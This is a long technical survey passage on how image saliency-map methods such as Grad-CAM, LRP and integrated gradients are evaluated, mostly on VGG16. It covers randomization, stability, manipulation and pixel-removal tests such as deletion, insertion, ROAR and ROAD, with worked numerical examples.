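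On VGG16, averaging made the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad maps more similar to their randomized versions but barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34. Noise had exaggerated the differences between methods, as Binder and colleagues argued, but most of the gap remained.

The Efficient test does not compare the two maps directly. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

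score = (entropy of the new map − entropy of the original map) ÷ entropy of the original map

To compute the entropy, the software sorts a map's scores into bins of equal width. The more evenly the pixels are spread over the bins, the higher the entropy. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the test score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expect a positive score from a faithful method, because a random network gives less definite predictions. Among ten methods tested on four combinations of network and dataset, including VGG16 on ImageNet, none was consistently best, and none of their maps became as disordered as a purely random map.

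This test removes SSIM's preference for noise, but it can miss changes in which pixels are highlighted, because entropy depends only on how many pixels have each score. If randomization moved a bright patch from the dog to the sky, the map's entropy could stay the same, and the test score would then be zero.

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original, Smooth and Efficient randomization tests to Grad-CAM on VGG16 and two other networks, and got values at or near zero every time. In the original and Smooth tests, zero means that the map changed completely. In the Efficient test, as Hedström and colleagues define it, zero means that the map became no more complex. The paper treats low values as good in all three tests, but concludes that the tests are not suited to Grad-CAM.

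*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and compares absolute rankings and edge directions instead. It reports the similarity after randomizing all the convolutional and fully connected layers of a ResNet-50. LIME and a version of SHAP then gave uniform maps, because covering segments no longer affected the network's output. The paper counts a uniform map as having zero similarity to the original. Methods that use only the output can therefore pass this test easily, even if their maps of the trained network are inaccurate.

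Comparing the maps for two classes requires no random weights, but it can also mislead. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of aerial and satellite images, warns that the two maps can be disproportionately similar when a class that both share dominates the explanation. High similarity is more informative if the photograph contains separate evidence for each class, such as a cat on one side and a dog on the other.

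### Comparing one network with many random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need a control. If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network that has learned nothing, a convincing explanation of the trained network is weak evidence. The title refers to a similar control from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

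The paper proposes a statistical test. Researchers choose a measure of how well an explanation fits its network, then compute it for the trained network and for B random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, p is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none reaches the trained network's score, and 3/21 (about 0.14) if two do. Other controls, such as networks with only some layers randomized or networks trained on shuffled labels, can test narrower questions.

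The paper's own experiments are on language models. Simple classifiers using the internal activations of one of them, BERT, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But none did significantly better than the same kind of classifier using activations from BERT models with random weights. Chance was too easy a comparison because the words themselves already contained much of the information.

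The paper suggests measuring a saliency map's fit by the correlation between its scores and the actual effects of changing the input. But by this measure, a faithful method should fit random networks well too. If each network were just a weighted sum of the pixels, for example, gradient times input would correctly give the effect of setting any pixel to zero, whatever the weights. Every random network would then tie with the trained one, so a perfect method would get a p-value of 1.

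Scoring all the maps on the trained network would be more informative. Researchers could make one map from the trained VGG16 and 20 from copies with random weights, then test which map best predicts how the trained VGG16 responds when they cover parts of the photograph. If a method merely copies the photograph, its map from the trained network would predict these responses little better than its maps from the random networks.

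*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that beating random networks is a weak test, because several incompatible explanations can pass it. For a photograph of two identical dogs, a map highlighting the left dog and a map highlighting the right dog might both do better than every map from a random network.

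## Tests of stability when the prediction stays the same

Randomization tests change something that should matter and check that the map changes too. Stability tests change something that should not matter, such as a trace of invisible noise in the photograph, and check that the map stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a formal version of this demand, called Lipschitz stability:

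distance between two maps ≤ L × distance between the two images

A saliency method passes this test if the difference between any two images' maps is at most L times the difference between the images, with the same finite L for every pair. The vanilla gradient of a ReLU network fails because it can jump between images that are almost identical, and no finite L allows such jumps. A method that returned the same plain grey map for every photograph would pass with L = 0, so stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good.

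A stability test is fair only if the computation behind the prediction has stayed the same, and an unchanged label does not guarantee that. If VGG16 recognises a boxer by its muzzle in one photograph and by its ears in a nearly identical one, the two maps should differ. Even two networks that agree on every real photograph can have different gradients. Suppose one corner pixel has the value zero in every photograph. Giving it a weight of 100 instead of 0 changes no prediction, but it raises the gradient there from 0 to 100. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that a network's output on the data does not determine its gradients in directions that lead away from the data.

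### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a change that leaves the computation almost untouched. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. For a unit with one input and a weight of 2, the effect is:

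| | Original values | Shifted values |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit's constant | 0 | 2 |
| Unit's output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 1 |

Vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, although *Saliency Maps* gives the impression that vanilla gradient failed. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps.

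These three methods failed because they compared the digit with an image of zeros, which was black before the shift and white after it. Each map may be right about its own comparison, but the choice of number format should not determine which comparison the user gets. Integrated gradients with a black baseline passed because the value for black shifted along with the other pixel values.

A shift that differs from pixel to pixel can make that method fail too. Kindermans and colleagues started with a drawing of a cat and worked out a shift that would make the cat appear in the map of a digit. The cat appeared with gradient times input, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients. Undoing the shift before making the map would have removed the cat.

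This test was not run on VGG16. The border of zeros that VGG16 adds around the image would also have to shift, or the shift would not cancel near the edges. The lesson about baselines still applies, because a zero input represents a dull grey under VGG16's usual preprocessing.

### Invisible changes to the photograph

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and searched for tiny changes to photographs that would move the map's highlights without changing the label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the changes moved the highlights to the cloud above the truck. Vanilla gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were all vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

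With random noise of the same strength, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, but the overall shape of the maps changed little. Those pixels make up only about 2% of the map, so slight changes in their scores can push many of them out of the top 1,000.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network rather than the methods, because the gradient maps of the original and altered photographs each correctly show the network's sensitivity at that photograph. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) add that the altered photograph may contain stronger evidence for the same class, in which case the map should change. They therefore pasted in a small patch that caused a wrong prediction, and found they could design it so that Grad-CAM largely failed to highlight it.

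Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, ran a stricter test, and their main experiments used VGG16 on ImageNet. They held all the class probabilities nearly constant, not just the label, and steered the map towards a picture of their choice. Their search altered the photograph to minimise

(distance between its map and the chosen map)² + γ × (change in the network's output)²

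where γ sets the balance between the two aims. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant between jumps, which gives such a search no direction to follow. They therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search and then tested the altered photograph on the original VGG16.

The experiments altered 100 photographs for each of six methods, including vanilla gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, so that each photograph's map would match the map of another photograph. The new maps closely resembled their targets, no predicted label changed, and the output typically moved by about 0.001. In one example, the altered photograph's map became a line of text stating that the map had been manipulated. Smaller experiments on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results.

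Guided backpropagation's maps for VGG16 hardly change with the class being explained, yet they are still too sensitive to changes in the pixels.

Dombrowski and colleagues needed the network's weights for their search, but Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (*eXIAA*, 2025) needed only the predictions and the maps. In a single step, they changed maps of ResNet-18 and of a vision transformer, a newer kind of classifier, without changing the predicted probabilities.

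### Why a small step can turn the map around

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute their result to curvature. All images with the same logit form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp folds, so the gradient's direction changes only at the folds.

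Replacing each ReLU with a function called softplus rounds off the folds:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

With a large β, softplus is almost a ReLU. Suppose a unit's input z rises from −0.05 to 0.05. With β = 100, the slope of softplus jumps from 0.007 to 0.993, but with β = 1 it only creeps from 0.488 to 0.512. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, as long as the gradient does not come too close to zero, its direction changes by at most

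β × C × distance moved along the surface

where C depends on the network's weights. The proof covers the gradient only, not LRP or guided backpropagation.

"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" proposes replacing the network's ReLUs with softplus functions, a smooth approximation whose parameter β is set to around 1, when computing the map. The original network still makes the prediction. For all six methods, this produced maps of manipulated photographs that were close to the original maps. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed many more passes through the network. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful than attacks on the ordinary maps.

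But the smoothed map describes a different function from the one that classified the photograph. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps with a small β look more like those of guided backpropagation and LRP. On VGG16, both of these methods can produce nearly the same map for different classes, so smoothing might make maps more stable but less sensitive to the class. Users can check this by comparing smoothed maps for two classes.

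*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives guarantees for 12 methods. These guarantees apply to single pixels, whereas earlier ones typically limited how much a map as a whole could change. They protect a pixel's result against small changes to the image, even if that result is wrong.

### The same probabilities from different logits

Most saliency methods explain a logit, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that anyone can therefore add the same function of the image to every logit without changing a single probability. Take two classes and two pixels with values a and b, both equal to 1, and add 5b to both logits:

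| | Original network | After adding 5b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "cat" | 2a = 2 | 2a + 5b = 7 |
| Logit for "dog" | b = 1 | 6b = 6 |
| Probability of "cat" | 73% | 73% |
| Gradient of the "cat" logit at a and b | 2 and 0 | 2 and 5 |
| Gradient of "cat" logit minus "dog" logit | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every image, but in this example the second network's map for "cat" gives its highest score to b, a pixel that makes "cat" less likely.

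*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modified VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, without changing its predictions. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

Nobody has altered the standard VGG16 in this way, but it was trained to give correct probabilities, which did little to constrain what its logits have in common. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that logit gradients seem sensible because the network has implicitly learned what images of each class look like. If so, the map for "boxer" shows what would make the photograph more typical of a boxer, which need not be what distinguishes a boxer from other breeds. In their experiments with a ResNet on small photographs, training that strengthened this implicit knowledge made the gradient maps clearer,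 and training that weakened it made them noisier.

Explaining a probability, or the difference between two logits, avoids the ambiguity but does not make gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small ripple to the training loss, such as 0.001 × sin(10,000 × pixel value), changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10.

Studies disagree on which output works best in practice. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, but suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because the gradients of a confident prediction nearly vanish. By contrast, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM methods did better with probabilities, while methods like integrated gradients did better with logits.

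### The photograph that became an airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" fell from 0.1 to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise.

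The opposite reading is that these maps reveal little about why VGG16 chose "airliner". The probabilities help to test this. Their ratio, 0.9999 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, means that the logit for "airliner" was about 46 higher than the one for "boxer". The maps for the two animals don't show this gap. "Boxer" also went from about 1.4 ahead of "tiger cat" to about 8.7 behind it, so the alteration must have moved at least one of those two logits by 5 or more, rather than only raising "airliner".

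A map that did address the decision would have to compare classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before the final ReLU, a Grad-CAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of such comparisons:

map for class c = p(c) × sum over other classes k of p(k) × (logit map of c − logit map of k)

In the altered photograph, "airliner" has nearly all the probability, so the probability map for "boxer" is essentially the boxer map minus the airliner map. If the dog's head scores 5 in the boxer map and 9 in the airliner map, the ordinary boxer map shows a bright dog, even though subtracting the airliner map gives the head a score of −4. Subtraction also cancels anything that all the logits share.

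Selvaraju and colleagues show no map for "airliner", so their example doesn't allow this comparison. Their maps suggest that VGG16's last convolutional layer still responded to the animals, which is useful for finding them. It is reasonable to call this robustness in a tool that locates objects, but not in an explanation of the decision, because the decision had changed completely and the maps had not. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) makes a similar objection to maps of a single logit and proposes using the full decision instead.

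### Changing only the method's settings

A saliency map can change even when the network and the photograph stay the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the settings of several methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 rather than VGG16. Changing only the random seed noticeably changed LIME's maps. The seed determines which segments of the photograph LIME covers, so this variation is sampling error, which more samples should reduce.

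Other settings change what the method measures. Bansal and colleagues made occlusion maps of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide by hiding one square of the image at a time, and squares up to 29 pixels wide gave blank maps. With a ball only 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the size of the square and eventually became larger than the ball. These maps can all be correct, since hiding a small patch and hiding a large one have different effects, but a reader needs to know the size of the square to interpret them.

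Averaging scores over a dataset hides much of this variation, so a user who needs to explain the prediction for one photograph should rerun the method on it with several seeds.

### Is the method unstable, or the network?

Applying one exact method to two networks helps to separate instability caused by the method from instability caused by the network. Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with versions that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. After they added random noise to the photographs, the rank correlation between old and new vanilla gradient maps was about 36 times higher for the adversarially trained networks. Because the method was the same, much of the instability came from the ordinary networks. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50. It did not make LIME's maps, which depend on covering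 whole segments, consistently steadier.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made gradient maps steadier when the image changed, but could also make them change more when the logits barely changed. Smoothing the feature maps as well improved both kinds of stability on three datasets of small or easily distinguished images.

The cause is often the combination of method and network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compared medical image classifiers. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, Inception v3 looked more stable than DenseNet-201 (overlap scores of 0.777 and 0.699), but the ranking reversed with another method. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Grad-CAM++ had an instability score of 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on a vision transformer, although a few extreme images dominated the transformer's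 average. Attention Rollout scored only 0.090 on the same transformer, but its maps were nearly flat.

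## Tests that remove pixels, with and without retraining the network

If a map correctly ranks pixels by how much they matter to VGG16, removing the top-ranked ones should make the class score fall quickly. Removal tests measure this drop and are now among the most common ways to compare saliency methods. But VGG16 needs a number at every pixel, so removed pixels must be replaced with other values, and the network responds to those values as well as to the loss of the original pixels.

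### Pixel flipping

The earliest of these tests is called pixel flipping because it inverted pixels in images of handwritten digits. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) explains that nearly every pixel in those images is black or white, so inverting one was enough to destroy its information. Inversion doesn't reliably do this in colour photographs, where a medium grey becomes almost the same grey.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to photographs. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches with the saliency map. Then they filled the top patch with random values, recorded the class score, moved on to the next patch, and stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the whole process ten times to reduce the effect of chance in the random values. A method's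 result is the average drop in the score:

AOPC = average over all images of [sum for k = 0 to L of (original score − score after k patches)] ÷ (L + 1)

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", L is the number of patches removed, and higher is better.

Five researchers tested LRP, DeconvNet and the vanilla gradient on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Neither of the two networks they used was VGG16. LRP ranked first on all three datasets and DeconvNet second. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, but they point out that the test doesn't rely on LRP's principle of sharing out the score.

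Their most useful addition was a control that removed patches in random order. Removing any patch tends to lower the score, so a drop means little unless it is compared with the drop from random removal. On one dataset of scenes, the vanilla gradient did worse than the random order.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two related scores along with RISE. The deletion score is computed as follows:

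1. Run the photograph through the network and record the probability of the class.
2. Set the next N pixels in the map's ranking to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until all the pixels are zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A low area is good, because it means that the probability fell early. Here are two maps of the same prediction:

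| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, map A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Probability, map B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |

The area is the sum of the probabilities, with the first and last halved, multiplied by the step of 0.25. For map A, this is 0.25 × (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.21. Map A scores better because the first quarter of its ranking contained most of what the prediction depended on.

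The insertion score instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in the map's order, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for restoring and deleting pixels. They restored pixels onto a blurred canvas because it produces fewer sharp edges than a plain one, on which the network might classify an oval region as a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value to make the probability fall as fast as possible. Blurring a small area hardly affects a good classifier, which can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

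Their results for VGG16 on ImageNet were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE has the best score on both tests, but its deletion score beats LIME's by only 0.0034 and varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0025. RISE may also have an advantage because it builds its maps from the network's responses to images with parts set to zero, and the deletion test measures similar responses. The table includes no method that scores single pixels by gradients. It also has no random order for comparison, so it can't show how much any of these maps improves on chance.

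Later papers often copy such scores instead of measuring them again, which can introduce errors. *Interpret the Predictions of Deep Networks via Re-Label Distillation* (2024) lists the same VGG16 figures but swaps the deletion scores of Grad-CAM and occlusion, which makes occlusion look like the better method.

Neither score is suitable for comparing networks, because both depend on how confident the network is. If a network gave half the probability at every step in the example, map A's area would fall from 0.21 to 0.11 without any change in the ranking of the pixels. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) found this effect among 12 ImageNet networks, none of them a VGG. Adversarially trained networks, which are less confident, got better deletion scores and worse insertion scores than ordinary networks. Petsiuk and colleagues' results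 show a similar pattern, with all four methods getting better deletion scores but worse insertion scores on VGG16 than on the more accurate ResNet-50.

### Why insertion and deletion can favour different maps

Suppose a photograph shows two identical dogs, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 if it can see the head and body of at least one of them, and zero otherwise. Divide the photograph into four equal patches, one for each head and one for each body. Map C ranks the two heads first, while map D ranks the whole left dog first:

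| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Deletion, map D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insertion, map C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Insertion, map D | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Map C scores better on deletion because removing both heads disrupts the evidence for both dogs. Map D scores better on insertion because it completes one dog sooner. A map does well on deletion if it ranks highly the patches that are necessary for the prediction, and well on insertion if the patches it ranks highly are enough to produce the prediction. Both maps are reasonable, and no single ranking of these four patches gets the best result on both scores.

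*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that the early steps of deletion stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts far from it. A spread-out map helps the insertion score because it restores useful secondary evidence along the way. In the paper's tests of its own method on MobileNetV2, a coarser grid improved the insertion score, while sharper maps did better on deletion. The paper favors deletion because it tests the network closer to the image being explained.

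*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared methods on ImageNet photographs, and its results fit this explanation. RISE, whose maps are smooth, had the best insertion score (0.50), ahead of LRP and DeepLIFT (both 0.28). LRP and DeepLIFT had the best deletion score (both 0.014), ahead of RISE (0.044), so the choice of test determined which method came first. The scores varied a lot from image to image, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for insertion.

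### Missing evidence or damage?

The main objection to removal tests is that the altered photographs are out-of-distribution. VGG16 learned from intact photographs and was not trained to treat scattered grey dots as missing information. When the probability falls, the cause may be the loss of the original pixels or the network's response to the dots.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, but the first network couldn't use it in that form.

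Removing pixels in random order shows how much damage to expect, but this control removes the problem only if it does the same kind of damage as removing pixels in the map's order. Ten thousand scattered grey pixels create edges all over the photograph, while a single grey block of the same area creates edges only around its border. Removing pixels in the order given by a noisy map therefore damages the photograph differently from using a smooth map, even if the two maps are equally faithful.

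### Replacement value, patch size and removal order

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the replacement value matters, using maps of a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. The study removed patches in four ways. The first three filled the patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value, or the lowest value in the scan. A transformer passes information between patches through adjustable weights called attention. The fourth method, attention masking, blocks a patch's attention to take the patch out of the calculation, so it needs no replacement value.

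These are deletion scores based on the network's confidence, so lower is better:

| Ranking | Extremely dark | Scan's lowest value | Extremely bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

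(Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention weights with gradients.)

With the extremely dark fill, all five rankings are within 0.012 of each other, and HiResCAM looks worse than random. With attention masking, every method clearly beats random, and Grad-CAM's lead over random grows from 0.008 to 0.176. The dark and bright values were outside the range of every test scan, so the damage they did probably hid most of the differences between the maps.

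Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence is weaker at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column. The choice between deletion and insertion scores has a clearer effect lower in the table. With attention masking, Grad-SAM and HiResCAM have almost the same deletion score, but HiResCAM has the higher insertion score (0.583, against 0.525 for Grad-SAM and 0.505 for a random order).

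The study used 116 test scans, and the network classified 57% of them correctly, so the study's exact ranking may not apply elsewhere. It also reports two different scores for another method, GMAR, on what appears to be the same test. VGG16 has no attention weights to block, so anyone who tests it has to choose a replacement value for the removed pixels.

The order of removal can matter even more. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) compared eight methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. It ranked the methods once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. In the second test, a good map should keep the accuracy high for longer. When the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so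 a method's place in one could not be used to predict its place in the other.

Patch size had a milder effect in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), which divided photographs into 4, 16 or 64 patches. The methods' rankings correlated at 0.93 between 4 and 16 patches, and at 0.90 between 16 and 64. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM did slightly better with larger patches, possibly because a lack of detail doesn't lower a map's score when the patches are large.

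### Retraining after every removal

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of damage with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use a trained network to make a saliency map for every training and test image. In each image, they replace the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels ranked highest in the map with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so that it has learned from images with the same kind of damage, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map is supposed to be, because the replaced pixels contained information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

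They used ResNet-50 and three datasets, and trained five networks for each setting. With 90% of the pixels removed from ImageNet photographs, the average accuracy was:

| Ranking used to remove pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

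The three basic methods did worse than random, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Squaring each noisy gradient before averaging greatly improved the results, as did VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

The common summary of this result, "saliency maps are worse than random", is too simple for the vanilla gradient. The gradients in the table kept their signs, so pixels with strongly negative gradients were removed last. Vanilla gradient maps usually show absolute values, which rank the pixels in the same order as squared values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, all three did slightly better than random, which is still poor for methods with access to the whole network.

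The more basic problem is that retraining produces a different network. Suppose VGG16 recognises boxers by their muzzles, and a faithful map highlights the muzzles. If researchers cover the muzzle in every training photograph, the new network may learn to use the ears and be just as accurate. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the map gets a bad score, even though it was right about the original VGG16. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly objects that ROAR, because it measures a series of retrained networks, reveals more about which features are important in the dataset than about any particular network.

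Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They test several levels of removal because, if several features carry the same information, accuracy should fall sharply once the last of them is removed.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data, but this check shows the problem fairly clearly. Each example had 16 inputs, all containing the same random noise, and only four of them also contained a signal that determined the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the other 12 inputs first and called this the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, removing inputs in this order still made a simple linear model's accuracy fall quickly. With ROAR, accuracy held up until the four informative inputs began to be removed. They took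 this difference as a success for ROAR.

But the original model did use those 12 inputs. If one input is signal plus noise and another is noise alone, a model can subtract the second from the first to recover the signal. The best linear fit to the data does this, so it gives the 12 inputs nonzero weights. Removing them harms that model, as the test without retraining correctly showed. ROAR tests whether a new model could manage without them, which it could.

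ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, which takes 120 rounds of training. The paper therefore used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) ran the test on a 9-layer VGG, not VGG16, and trained it on the similarly small CIFAR-100.

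### Smooth maps have an advantage

Smoothness also improves a map's ROAR score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than the paper's own method. The paper suggests that their smoother maps may be the reason. Smoothing the maps from its own method raised their score to about the same level.

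Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this idea on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, with two rankings that had nothing to do with any network. One removed random single pixels and the other removed a single rectangle at a random position. After retraining, the accuracy was:

| Share of the photograph removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
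| Random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

ROAR rates the random rectangle as by far the better explanation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are very similar, so a network can recover much of what scattered holes remove, but it can't recover a bird's head from the sky around it.

Song and colleagues then blurred ordinary saliency maps slightly before using them, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about what the network does. The strong results for squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad may therefore have come partly from the shape of the regions they removed. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread widely over the image. Removing scattered random pixels is too easy a control for such maps, and a fairer one would remove regions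 of the same size and shape from random places.

### Class information in the shape of the holes

Retraining can also give a good map a bad score. For example, a network might be trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map highlights the object, so the test covers it with grey. The retrained network can then use the position of the grey area to classify the image. Its accuracy stays high, so the map appears to have failed.

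Rong and colleagues found that this happens with real photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 only on masks of CIFAR-10 photographs, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels a saliency map had selected. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their remedy is to make the holes hard to see. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

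missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and the diagonal ones are 0.6, the pixel becomes 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. When some of the neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise detect the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

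This made the results of the two removal orders much more similar. With retraining, the rank correlation between the results for "most relevant first" and "least relevant first" rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it now correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining and call the test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method with ROAD took 33 seconds, compared with more than an hour with ROAR.

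Rong and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with eight methods, all variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, although a check on larger photographs of food supported the results. Agreement between two removal orders is only indirect evidence that either is correct. They note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method might be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

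The filling works well for scattered pixels, but if the test removes a whole dog from a 224-pixel photograph, averaging from the edges inwards leaves a smooth smear unlike anything in VGG16's training images. Smooth maps also keep their advantage. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Testing one patch at a time

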